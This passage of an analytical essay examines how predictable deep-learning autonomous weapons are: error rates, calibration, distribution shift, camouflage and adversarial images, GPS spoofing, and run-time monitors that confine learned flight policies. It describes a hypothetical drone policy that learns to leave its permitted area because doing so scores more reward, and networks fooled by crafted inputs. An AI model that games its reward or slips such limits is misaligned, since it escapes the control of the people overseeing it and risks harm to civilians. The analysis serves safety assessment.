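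The same arithmetic applies to weapons without deep learning. By the Defense Science Board's count, there were about 4,000 friendly flights in Iraq for every enemy missile Patriot faced. If Patriot's hand-written criteria had wrongly flagged one flight in 4,000, they would have produced about as many false flags as there were real missiles. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) describes the use of face recognition to look for one particular person. The ratio of non-targets to targets is even worse for a weapon that does this. If it wrongly matched one face in 10,000, it would flag about ten strangers in a crowd of 100,000 and at most the one person it was looking for.

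All these figures count each object once, although a circling weapon may photograph the same lorry hundreds of times. If each picture had an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged as a target, the chance of at least one false alarm in a hundred pictures would be 63 per cent. In practice, successive pictures look alike, so the true chance lies between 1 and 63 per cent. Testers report false alarms in various units. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) lists both false alarms per frame and the share of the picture that false alarms cover, and warns that the second measure may undercount small ones. A commander needs to know the number of false engagements per mission, and the most direct way to measure this is to test whole missions.

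### When a score of 0.9 means nine in ten

The common reading of a 0.9 score as a 90 per cent chance of being right is correct only if the network is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten objects with scores near 0.9 really are launchers. Testers check this by grouping objects with similar scores. If 200 objects scored about 0.9 and only 150 of them were launchers, the network was right 75 per cent of the time and its scores were too high.

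Overconfidence is common. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) examined a network that judged whether a picture contained a vehicle and found its scores too close to 0 and 1. A correction formula made the scores less extreme but left them in the same order, so it does not help the network distinguish launchers from lorries. A network can also be well calibrated without being useful. If one object in a hundred is a launcher, a network that gave every object a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated but unable to distinguish launchers from other objects.

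A correction can also make calibration worse if the testers define "correct" badly. This happened when Zhang and Su used a standard training method. Among the people who stood out least from their background, the average gap between score and correctness grew from 0.0689 to 0.0761. Under this method, a detection was correct only if its box overlapped the true one by at least half. For a person 4 pixels wide and 12 high, a box that is two pixels off sideways and one pixel off vertically overlaps by only 30 per cent, although it sits on the person. Of the matched detections, 80.2 per cent were correct under the overlap criterion and 97.1 per cent under one that tolerates small shifts, so anyone who receives an error rate needs to know what the testers counted as an error.

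Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a network is well calibrated on a test set in which half the objects are launchers, so a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that the object is a launcher. The commander's box contains one launcher for every 99 other objects. If the objects otherwise look the same as in the test, the odds at that score fall to nine to 99, and the object is a launcher only about one time in twelve. Engineers can correct for this with an estimate of how many launchers the box contains, but if the launchers move every few hours, the commander may have only a rough one.

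### What published tests have found

Most published tests of detectors report average precision. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets, and recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds. Average precision combines the two across all thresholds. A score of 100 per cent means that the detector finds every target and flags nothing wrongly. Average precision is useful for comparing detectors, but it does not give the false-flag rate at any one threshold.

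The most realistic of the recent tests is reported in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), by Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues from European research institutes and defence companies. They ran publicly available detectors, trained on civilian pictures, on 3,316 frames from 80 unpublished videos of tanks, armoured vehicles, cars and people at a military site in France and near a test facility in Norway. On the aerial footage, the best detector reached an average precision of 18.7 per cent as supplied, and the best result after extra training on drone pictures of Chinese cities was 27.1 per cent. On a stricter measure, which requires the boxes drawn around objects to fit more closely, no detector exceeded 10 per cent for small objects seen from the air. For large images of people, all the detectors as supplied reached at least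 58 per cent.

It is hard to estimate from these low figures how often a weapon would engage the wrong target. Detectors lost some points because their boxes left out a tank's gun barrel, which would hardly matter to a weapon. But the researchers also put military and civilian vehicles in a single class, so a detector earned full marks for labelling a bus a "vehicle". A weapon that treated every vehicle as a target would attack the bus. All the aerial footage came from 13 videos at the French site. The study supports the researchers' conclusion that detectors for military use still need training on military pictures, and it shows that civilian results can be a poor guide to military performance.

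In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) trained a network on military pictures. Their 1,700 drone images were labelled for seven classes, including tanks, artillery, radars and soldiers, and they made four versions of the set to imitate greyscale, thermal and night-vision cameras and light fog. Precision ranged from 62 to 75 per cent and recall from 56 to 67 per cent, so at least a quarter of the detections were wrong and about a third or more of the objects were missed. The thermal images were recoloured photographs, which cannot show heat. Precision also depends on how common targets are. The pictures averaged more than two labelled objects each, and the same network would have far lower precision over farmland with a launcher every few kilometres.

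Some published results are much better. Safdar and colleagues, whose camera stood on the ground, reported an average precision of 99.6 per cent for four vehicles at the distances they had trained on, 1 to 2.5 kilometres, but 37.7 per cent at 3 kilometres. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* reports that recent methods do so well on the classic radar test sets that the sets are hardly useful for comparing them any more. Armies may have better systems and far more data than they publish, and Safdar and colleagues attribute the lack of large public infrared sets to confidentiality. The public evidence shows that a detector's performance can fall from almost perfect to poor with a modest change in the test, so a manufacturer's figure is of little use without a description of the test behind it. The evidence does not show how often a fielded weapon would make a false engagement.

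### A rate and a single engagement

Suppose testing has shown a commander that 1 per cent of her weapon's engagements will be false in the setting where she means to use it. If the errors are independent, an army that carries out 10,000 engagements can expect about 100 false ones, with about a 95 per cent chance that the number is between 80 and 120. The number is much harder to predict over 100 engagements, where there is a 37 per cent chance of no false engagement, a 37 per cent chance of exactly one and a 26 per cent chance of more. For any single engagement, she knows only that it will probably be right. An insurer can similarly predict about how many houses will burn down in a year without knowing which.

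A known rate therefore gives her technical predictability, but only part of the operational predictability she wants. The weapon's behaviour tonight will depend on where a lorry happens to park and how the light falls on it. As with a mine, this part of the uncertainty comes from the surroundings and would remain even if the weapon ran on hand-written rules.

Deep learning does add some unpredictability, however. A Phalanx crew can at least say what the gun will do if a fast object approaches. If a lorry carrying steel pipes drives into the area that a deep-learning weapon is searching, the commander can know only how often the weapon selected such lorries as targets in tests, and only if the testers thought to try them.

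The testers can narrow this gap by measuring rates for separate kinds of object. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* summarises advice from the analyst Larry Lewis, who argues that single errors are hard to anticipate but tend to fall into similar categories, for which armies can plan. If pipe lorries turn out to be a problem, the commander can keep the weapon away from building sites. But each category needs its own trials. If the testers spread 3,000 clean trials evenly over 30 kinds of object, each kind gets 100 trials and an upper limit of 3 per cent on its error rate. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent for every kind would take 90,000 clean trials. Even then, the testers could not be sure what the weapon would do when it met a particular pipe lorry, because the result would still be a rate.

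## Selecting targets: unfamiliar conditions and deception

Testers measure a network's error rate under particular conditions, and conditions in a war may differ. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" when the conditions in use differ from those in training and testing. The network's weights stay fixed, but it can make many more errors on unfamiliar images.

### From the test range to the search area

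Suppose the testers took their pictures on a dry training ground in summer, and the commander sends the weapon over farmland in a wet November, where hedges, mud and standing water replace pale sand. A person looking for a launcher would have little trouble with the change, but the ground around an object also affects the network's score. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, list road networks, urban layouts, lighting and camera angle among the differences between regions that make vehicle detectors worse. For landmines lying on the surface, *SULAND v2* (2026) adds soil texture, slope and season. Few studies of landmine detection have explicitly tested how detectors perform when conditions change, so their published scores may be a poor guide to which detector would still work in new conditions.

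Weather can hide parts of an object. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* describes an experiment in which researchers covered pictures of military vehicles with simulated rain, in steps from no cover to complete cover. When the rain covered about 80 per cent of the picture, one network's accuracy fell by 60 percentage points. When a different pattern hid the same share, that network's accuracy fell by only about 22 points, so a user could not have predicted the loss just from knowing how much of a vehicle would be hidden.

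Fitting a newer camera also changes every input to the network, even if nothing on the ground has changed. Infrared cameras work at night, which removes one source of variation, but *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) reports substantial shifts within and between collections of infrared drone images, which differ in sensor, flying height, weather and time of day.

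If the enemy uses a type of launcher that was not in the training pictures, the network can only score it against the classes it was trained on. Battle damage also changes how familiar vehicles look. A launcher that has lost its tubes may score low, and a burnt-out one may still score high and draw the weapon to a wreck.

Civilian use of military-looking objects poses the same problem as a captured launcher. If a farmer buys a surplus army lorry, it should no longer be selected as a target but still looks the same, so a sharper camera or a larger network would not help.

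Testing in one region can also hide weaknesses elsewhere. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* describes a hypothetical weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe. If its engineers keep adjusting it until it passes the European tests, it may get worse in the tropics, even though its training included tropical images. This is a familiar problem with tuning a system to a narrow test.

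### Shortcuts

Some shifts reduce accuracy far more than their size would suggest, because the network never relied on the launcher itself. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail in harder conditions, such as the real world. In target recognition, a shortcut typically relies on a feature that merely accompanied the target in training.

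For example, suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures of launchers and 1,000 of other vehicles. The army photographed the launchers at its bases, so 970 of them stand on concrete, compared with only 30 of the other vehicles. A network that outputs "launcher" whenever it detects concrete is right 97 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the weights to reduce error, and the labels don't indicate that the network should rely on the vehicle rather than the concrete.

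The testers then try the network on pictures they had set aside from the same collection, and it again scores 97 per cent. In the war, the enemy parks its launchers under trees, and farmers park their lorries in concrete yards. If 10 per cent of launchers and 60 per cent of other vehicles stand on concrete, the network correctly classifies 10 per cent of the launchers and 40 per cent of the other vehicles. Hughes warns of this problem, in which a deep-learning program can appear to work as intended when it does not.

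In Zhang and Su's tests, a new background changed a detector's confidence in detecting a person whose image had not changed. Tests like these are better evidence than the much-repeated story of an army network that learned to separate sunny photographs from cloudy ones instead of finding tanks, which nobody seems to have traced to a documented experiment. In the simulated-rain experiment, maps of the areas one network responded to were centred on the vehicle in clear pictures. The areas spread partly to the background when rain covered 20 per cent of the picture, and were mostly off the vehicle at 70 per cent. These maps are only illustrations from a few pictures, but they suggest a network can change what it relies on as conditions worsen.

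### A ceiling on the error in use

Mathematicians have worked out how far the error can rise. The standard result, due to Ben-David and colleagues, appears in *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) in a form equivalent to this:

ε(use) ≤ ε(test) + ½*d* + β

A network's error in use is at most the sum of its error in testing, a measure of how far the two settings differ, and the lowest combined error that any one model could achieve on both. If these are 2, 15 and 3 per cent, the error in use cannot exceed 20 per cent.

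The proof compares the weapon's network, *h*, with *h*\*, the model of the same kind that has the lowest sum of error in testing and error in use. β is that sum. If *h* gets an object wrong in use, either *h*\* gets it wrong too or the two models disagree about it. So the error of *h* in use is at most the error of *h*\* in use plus the rate at which the two models disagree there.

The rate at which *h* and *h*\* disagree in use is unknown, but *d* limits it. The largest gap, over all pairs of models of this kind, between how often a pair disagrees in testing and how often it disagrees in use is ½*d*. So *h* and *h*\* disagree in use at most ½*d* more often than in testing. In testing, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their test errors. Adding the pieces together gives the formula.

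Engineers can estimate *d* from unlabeled pictures of both settings, but before a mission they may have none from the second setting. Sending a reconnaissance drone over the box helps with terrain and light. However, the drone cannot photograph paint the enemy has not yet applied to its vehicles, or weather that has not arrived, so the second term is unknown in advance.

β is harder still to measure, because it needs correct labels from the place of use. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) warns that if it is too large, there is no guarantee that a model trained in one setting will do well in the other. The farmer's lorry shows why. If the same picture calls for "engage" in the test set and "pass over" in the search area, every model must be wrong in one of them. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the same point in general terms: even two settings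 whose pictures do not differ at all may not allow a model to carry over.

The true error may be far below the upper limit the formula gives, because many differences between settings do not increase the error. For flexible models such as deep networks, the limit can exceed 100 per cent, which makes it uninformative.

### An unknown share of unfamiliar cases

A commander usually faces a mix of familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Suppose her weapon's network classifies 98 per cent of objects correctly in familiar conditions and 60 per cent in unfamiliar ones. If *u* is the share of objects encountered in unfamiliar conditions, the network's overall accuracy is 0.98(1 − *u*) + 0.60*u*, or 0.98 − 0.38*u*.

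| Share of unfamiliar objects | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0% | 20 |
| 5% | 96.1% | 39 |
| 10% | 94.2% | 58 |
| 25% | 88.5% | 115 |
| 50% | 79.0% | 210 |
| 100% | 60.0% | 400 |

To keep errors below 5 per cent, the share of unfamiliar objects must stay below about 8 per cent. If she knows only that the share is between 5 and 50 per cent, she should expect between 39 and 210 errors per thousand objects. Further tests in familiar conditions would measure the 98 per cent accuracy more precisely but would barely narrow this range.

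The example also understates her difficulty, because it treats the 60 per cent as known. Each unfamiliar condition has its own accuracy, and nobody has measured it for most of them. She also can't work out the share of selections that will be false from overall accuracy alone, because that share depends on how rare launchers are.

### Deception

An enemy can also create unfamiliar cases on purpose by camouflaging vehicles, setting out decoys or altering the appearance of its equipment. Armies should expect this because, as Hughes notes, the laws of war treat camouflage as a legitimate ruse.

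Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, measured the effect of ordinary camouflage on a detector. They trained it on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle in plain view. Its average precision was 86.6 out of 100 on new pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles, but 56.8 on 303 pictures of camouflaged vehicles, which covered seven of the types. The drop ranged from about 11 points for one kind of camouflage to more than 30 for another.

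The importance of this result for weapons is uncertain. The 30-point drop does not measure how often a weapon would attack the wrong target. The detector mainly had trouble telling similar types of vehicle apart, and a weapon that confused two types of enemy tank would often still hit a military target. But the researchers used pictures from the web, mostly close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicles remained easy to see. A vehicle seen from the air covers far fewer pixels, so camouflage might hide it altogether.

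In the same study, training repaired part of the damage. When the researchers used an image-editing program to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures, the score on real camouflage rose to 69.9, recovering 13 of the 30 points lost, and the score on uncamouflaged vehicles did not fall. Covering parts of the training pictures with black bars instead raised the camouflage score to 62.6. But the edited pictures gave no improvement on one kind of camouflage, which the editing program reproduced badly. That score rose only after the researchers adapted the program with 14 real examples, and the version that did best on this kind did worse on camouflage overall. Defenders thus need to know roughly what the deception will look like, which gives an enemy good reason to use a different kind.

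In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to a picture too slight for a person to notice could make a network misclassify it. Many of the altered pictures also misled other networks that had been trained separately. Two years later, Anh Nguyen and colleagues produced images that meant nothing to people but that networks assigned to familiar classes with near certainty. These experiments altered digital files directly, whereas an enemy in the field can usually change only the scene in front of the camera. They show that a network can make errors a person would not, but not how often a weapon would be fooled.

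Camouflage mostly causes a weapon to fail to detect targets, which is a military problem more than a danger to civilians. A decoy causes a false engagement, which wastes a munition if the decoy is in an empty field but may kill people if it is in a street. Camouflage can also lead to false engagements, because an army that misses too many camouflaged targets may lower the threshold for engaging, and the weapon will then flag more lorries as targets.

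Deception also makes a network's error rate unstable. An enemy who discovers a weakness will exploit it, so the unfamiliar objects that the network handles worst will make up a larger share of what it sees. Natural conditions such as rain do not respond to the network's weaknesses in this way. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) accept that many engineering methods are proven in cars and factories, but argue that they still need validation under adversarial conditions. They propose basic adversarial testing by 2027 and an open robustness benchmark between 2027 and 2029.

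### More varied training

Engineers can make fewer conditions unfamiliar to a detector by collecting training pictures from more places and seasons, altering existing pictures, or generating new ones by computer. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) review these methods in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* and find that they help. Several of the studies they cite found that varied computer-made pictures improve a detector more than realistic computer-made ones. They also found that adding even a few real photographs can help considerably, possibly because the photographs keep the detector from relying on flaws in the artificial pictures.

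The number of images in a training set is a poor measure of their variety. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the maker of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, advertises deep learning from more than 800,000 frames. Played as video, that many frames would last 3.7 to 9.3 hours, depending on the frame rate. The makers probably selected them with care, as Wood and colleagues acknowledge, but we cannot tell from the number alone how many landscapes, seasons or vehicles they cover.

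Training a network for one setting can also make it worse in another. When Liezenga and colleagues gave their best detector extra training on drone pictures, it improved on aerial footage, but its score on footage from the ground fell from 29.7 to 21.9 per cent. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* reports that retraining only the last layer of a network on military vehicles raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6 to 88.0 per cent. However, its average accuracy over all degrees of simulated snow fell from 54 to 36 per cent of its accuracy on clear pictures. Multiplying these figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30 per cent before retraining and about 32 per cent after, so the network's result on clear pictures had become a much more misleading guide to its accuracy in snow.

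Larger networks did better in the same experiments. In one family of networks, average accuracy across all kinds and degrees of cover rose from about 39 per cent for the smallest, with 90 million weights, to about 68 per cent for the largest, with 1.88 billion. A network that large may be too big for the computer of an expendable drone.

If an army can obtain pictures from the new region, it can adapt the network to them. Fang and colleagues did this using aerial pictures with only rough labels, and improved on a detector trained only in the old region by 4 to 23 per cent. Such techniques now work on more than simple data, which was all Hughes, writing some years earlier, had thought them suitable for. However, the network must be tested again after any retraining.

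Hofmeijer and colleagues point out that wider training does not guarantee coverage of the conditions of use, because engineers cannot anticipate every variation. But engineers can find out which variations matter by generating images in which only one condition changes, such as the fog or the angle of the sun. If the simulation is faithful enough, this reveals some previously unknown weaknesses.

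### Recognising the unfamiliar and declining to engage

A weapon that could recognise an unfamiliar object could avoid targeting it. Several methods try to detect unfamiliar objects by measuring how uncertain the network is, or how far its internal values are from those it produced in training. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested both kinds of method on everyday photographs. When they set the cut-off to accept 95 per cent of familiar pictures as familiar, the uncertainty-based methods also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar pictures, on average.

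Their explanation is that these methods measure the wrong thing. A network trained only to separate cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes either from a dog. If the dog shares a feature that separates trucks from cars, the network may label it a truck with high confidence. Conversely, a familiar picture can produce an uncertain score because it shows two things at once.

Adding a class for "anything else" helps only if the examples resemble what later turns up. Li and colleagues trained a network to separate keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. It recognised bottles and cans as other things, but not hamsters and mice. Larger networks and more training data reduced the problem without removing it. The two remedies also conflict, because engineers train a network on varied pictures so that fog makes no difference to its output, and the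 better this works, the less useful that output is for detecting fog.

Even a weak method of detecting unfamiliar objects is of some use. Suppose the network from the table is given 1,000 objects, a quarter of them unfamiliar, and the method passes 95 per cent of the familiar objects and 60 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. The weapon then classifies about 863 objects and declines to judge the rest. If the method removes right and wrong answers equally within each group, about 74 errors remain, and the error rate falls from 11.5 to 8.6 per cent. The weapon is somewhat safer, but the commander still cannot tell what error rate to expect, because it depends on the share of unfamiliar objects, which is unknown.

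The method is more informative about a whole mission than about a single object. Among 200 familiar objects, it would wrongly mark about 10 as unfamiliar. If a quarter of the 200 really were unfamiliar, it would mark about 28. If the objects were independent, a mission with only familiar objects would produce a count that high less than once in 100,000 missions. The weapon could therefore stop searching when the count passed a limit, even if it had failed to mark most of the unfamiliar objects. Neighbouring objects are often alike, so testers would have to set the limit using results from whole missions. A single unfamiliar vehicle in an otherwise normal landscape would still not raise the count enough to stop the search.

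A loitering munition loses little by declining to engage, because it can keep circling or end the mission, but a gun that defends a ship from missiles can seldom hold fire safely.

### Drones with machine vision in Ukraine

Public evidence supports only modest conclusions about how such systems perform against an enemy who adapts, even in the war in Ukraine, which should be the best source. Wood and colleagues report that Ukrainian firms regard "last mile" guidance as a critical answer to Russian jamming. Typically a person picks the target over a video link, and a program on board follows it if the link fails. One manufacturer, TAF Drones, claims in its advertising that its module allows precise targeting after a lost connection, under electronic attack and against moving targets, but it gives no error rate.

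Many of these drones are not autonomous weapons in the ICRC's sense, because a person has already selected the target. Their task is also easier, because a tracking program has a picture of the target vehicle taken moments earlier in the same light, whereas a select function must recognise vehicles it has not encountered before. Success at tracking is therefore weak evidence of success at selecting targets.

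*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* gives no performance figures for Russia's Lancet or Ukraine's Saker Scout drone, both of which it lists as deployed. Sofia and colleagues write that AI-enabled navigation in Ukraine is associated with substantial improvements in mission effectiveness, but they give no figure, and navigation is a different function from target selection. Together these accounts show that both sides consider the technology worth using, but not how often a drone that selected its own target struck the wrong object. Even a published hit rate would not show this, because the drones that missed their targets might have crashed into empty fields or into civilian cars.

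### What any method of recognition would face

Much of this difficulty would exist without deep learning. Smoke hides a launcher from a person as well as from a program, and NATO aircrews bombed dummy tanks in Kosovo in 1999. A handwritten rule would also flag the farmer's army lorry. The bound on the error in use applies to every kind of classifier, including the Phalanx rule and the criteria that led a Patriot battery to fire on a Tornado. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that all learning systems may be prone to shortcuts, and point to similar problems in the study of animals and in education.

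Deep networks differ from simpler rules in the bound's second and third terms. The second term is the largest gap over all pairs of models of the same kind. Rules that use only speed and path give the same outputs whatever the colour of the sea, so a change of colour adds nothing to this term. Deep networks can respond to almost any feature of a picture, so almost any change in the surroundings can increase it. The same flexibility tends to make the third term smaller, because no rule about speed could separate parked launchers from parked lorries in either setting. An army that switches to a deep network can do a harder task but has weaker grounds for expecting its test results to hold in new surroundings.

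A frozen network also repeats its mistakes. A decoy that deceives one copy will deceive every other copy that receives the same sensor input, until engineers retrain the network, test it and distribute the new weights. Hand-written rules have the same weakness. Human gunners vary more, and they can warn each other the same day.

The commander has considerable control over the weapon's exposure to natural changes. If she uses it only in terrain and weather and with sensors that the testers covered, and soon after the tests, only a small share of the objects it encounters will be unfamiliar. She has much less control over what the enemy does to its vehicles, and those changes may have already made the last measured error rate out of date when she activates the weapon.

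## Navigating: staying within a designated area

Although an enemy can repaint its launchers, it cannot change the coordinates of the area the commander designated. It can still interfere with the signals the weapon uses to work out its own position.

To navigate, a weapon must estimate its position and choose where to go, and designers can use hand-written rules or a deep network for either task. One loitering munition might get its position from an ordinary satellite receiver and its route from a network. Another might use a network to estimate its position by matching camera images to a map, and then fly a search pattern that an officer typed in. A network that chooses the route is much easier to constrain than one that estimates the position.

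### Where am I?

Most drones rely on satellite navigation, such as the American GPS. A receiver measures how long signals from at least four satellites took to arrive, converts the times into distances and calculates the one position that fits them, usually to within a few metres. The signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). Jamming is easier to notice, because the receiver reports that it has no position, whereas a spoofed receiver keeps reporting a wrong one. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to imitate, but an enemy can still jam them.

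On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones heading for targets in Russia hit an empty fuel depot in Latvia, 40 kilometres from the Russian border. Ukraine's foreign minister blamed Russian electronic warfare for "deliberately diverting" them (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). On one night in November, at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace, and one alert covered a city of about 300,000 people (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). By early December, six drones had fallen on Estonian territory (Daily Baltic, 2026, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*).

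Spoofing may not explain all of this. Ukraine's minister had an obvious reason to blame Russia, and Estonia's defence minister also listed mistakes in setting the routes and physical damage from Russian air defences as possible causes. He had no confirmed explanation for a drone that crossed Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Estonia. Straying was also fairly rare. Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against targets near Estonia, and even if "thousands" means only 2,000, fewer than 2 per cent entered the country. More may have entered undetected, because Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. None of these reports attributes the straying to deep learning. The drones were apparently flying to targets that people had chosen, so they were not autonomous weapons. However, an autonomous weapon with the same receiver could stray just as far.

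A weapon that loses its satellite signal can fall back on inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. A program adds up the accelerations to get the speed, and adds up the speeds to get the distance travelled. Errors add up too, so a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration grows into a position error of ½ × 0.01 × *t*² metres after *t* seconds, which is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. This drift is easy to forecast, since engineers can measure the sensors' errors beforehand and calculate roughly how far off the position could be at any moment.

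### Position from a camera

Jammers work by radio, so they cannot block a camera. The US Navy tested a drone that navigates and lands without GPS because of jamming, according to Seapower Magazine's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026). A Ukrainian presidential adviser says Russia has fitted its Geran-4 and Geran-5 attack drones with a camera system that navigates by matching the terrain, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026).

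Engineers use cameras for navigation in two ways. Visual odometry estimates the aircraft's movement by measuring how far features on the ground shift from one frame to the next, but small errors accumulate, as they do with inertial sensors. Terrain matching calculates an absolute position by comparing the live image with a stored map, so errors do not accumulate. Mitchell, in *Uavos And Mira Aerospace Validate Navai For Reliable Uas Positioning*, describes a commercial system that combines the two.

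Terrain matching can be done without deep learning. American cruise missiles of the 1980s compared camera images with stored pictures using a method that programmers had written by hand. Such methods work well when the ground still looks much like the stored picture, but less well after snow or a harvest. To handle these changes better, engineers can train a neural network on pairs of pictures of the same place in different seasons. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and training adjusts the network's weights until pictures of the same place produce similar lists. In flight, the program searches for the part of the map whose list is closest to that of the live image.

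The learned method fails in much the same way as a select function does, because it returns some position for every image, even one of a village that shelling has flattened since the map was made, or of a square field that looks like hundreds of others. In *Oślepili drona nad otwartym oceanem. Sześć godzin później wynik zaskoczył*, a Polish article on an American test, Łysoń (2026) points out that a drone over land can use crossroads, treelines and buildings, whereas over the open ocean its camera mostly records waves, which keep moving and changing shape. Testers can measure how often the estimated position is more than, say, 30 metres off, but the result holds only for landscapes and seasons like those in the test.

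A simple program can check a position estimate against physics, but it has no comparable way to check whether a lorry has been mislabelled as a launcher. An aircraft that flies at 40 metres per second cannot have moved three kilometres in the last second, so the program can discard a match that implies it did and use the inertial estimate until it gets a better match. This check catches large, sudden errors more reliably than small, lasting ones.

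### Where shall I go?

Hand-written navigation software follows a list of waypoints, or a rule that generates them, such as "fly parallel lines 500 metres apart and turn at the edges". Anyone can draw the resulting route on a map before launch. This method fails when somebody types a wrong coordinate, or when the aircraft meets conditions the rule does not cover, such as a wind too strong for it to hold its line. An enemy can also easily anticipate the route, and the route does not adjust to what the sensors find along the way.

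Designers can get a more flexible route by training a policy, a network that takes in the aircraft's position, speed and sensor readings and outputs the next steering command. They train it by trial and error in a simulator. After each simulated flight, a program scores the flight, for example by how much ground the aircraft searched, and adjusts the network's weights to make the commands that preceded high scores more likely.

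The resulting policy maximises points, which may not achieve what the designers wanted. Suppose the drone earns one point for each square kilometre searched and loses five for leaving the box. If cutting a corner outside the box saves enough time to search another eight square kilometres, the drone gains three points by leaving, so training will favour leaving. A larger penalty would fix this example, but it would still apply only to situations that came up in the simulator. *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (2020) warns that a drone with a purely learned controller may be unsafe in conditions that its training set did not cover.

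The simulator may also be wrong about the aircraft or the weather, and even extensive training in it is of little help with a gust that it never produces. The US Air Force tests learned policies on the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 fighter. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) called it "critical" to fly the policies after training to check how real flight differs from the simulator. Defence Industry Europe reports that, in a recent project, students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School used billions of simulated missions to train a policy to evade missiles, and gave feedback on programs that measure how closely real flights match simulated ones.

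### A boundary that can be written in coordinates

For the select function, problems like these led to measured error rates that may not hold in a new place. The navigate function has a way out, because people can write down exactly what it must do. Put one corner of the commander's ten-kilometre box at zero and measure in metres, with *x* running east and *y* running north. The distance from the weapon to the nearest edge is then:

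*h* = the smallest of *x*, 10,000 − *x*, *y* and 10,000 − *y*

The weapon is inside the box if *h* is positive and outside if *h* is negative. The formula gives the right answer for every point on Earth's surface near the box, in fog or snow, and needs no training examples. In the same way, designers can add a corridor from the launch point, a maximum height, a village to avoid or a time limit.

Nobody can write the rule "engage only intended military targets" in this way. Designers use a network because no known formula separates the brightness values that a launcher produces from those that a lorry produces. A program that checked the select function's output would also have to recognise launchers. A second network could do this and would catch some of the first network's mistakes, but the two might well share others, since images altered to mislead one network often mislead separately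 trained ones. Designers can write exact limits on a few aspects of an engagement, such as the number of strikes, their location and the time after which none may occur, but a strike on a lorry inside the box at the right time would satisfy all of them.

Even a weapon that never crosses its boundary will operate in the wrong place if the commander draws that boundary around a village by mistake or someone loads last week's file. NASA engineers who built a geofence (a system that keeps a drone inside permitted airspace or out of forbidden airspace) borrowed the standards for airliners' navigation data, which require evidence that the data are accurate, current and uncorrupted.

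### Confining a policy that nobody can read

Since the requirement is exact, a simple separate program can enforce it while the learned policy flies. Engineers call such a program a run-time monitor, and the whole arrangement run-time assurance. The monitor needs a backup manoeuvre that ordinary code can fly, for example a level turn away from the boundary followed by circling. It then repeats these steps, perhaps ten times a second:

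1. It takes the policy's latest command and calculates where the aircraft would be a tenth of a second later if the command went through.
2. From that point, it calculates the path that the aircraft would follow if the backup manoeuvre began there.
3. It compares the whole of that path with the boundary, with an allowance for errors.
4. If the path stays inside, the monitor lets the command through. If any part of the path lies outside, the backup controller takes over immediately.

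The monitor lets a command through only after establishing that the aircraft will still have a safe escape route a moment later. If the next command would cut off that route, the backup controller takes the route instead. The monitor does not predict what the policy will do later. If the aircraft starts inside the area with room to turn, and the calculations are right, it stays inside whatever the policy outputs. The designers therefore don't have to prove anything about the network itself, which would be much harder.

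The commander cannot foresee the route an opaque policy will choose, but with a monitor she doesn't need to, because every route open to the weapon lies inside the area she assessed. She still can't tell which part of the area it will search first, and so which launcher it will find. If the launchers move every few hours, though, which launcher it finds would also be uncertain with hand-written waypoints.

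### The barrier condition

A *control barrier function* expresses the monitor's rule in one line. Let *h* stand for the safety margin, which is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. The condition is that in every safe state, the aircraft can carry out at least one command for which:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

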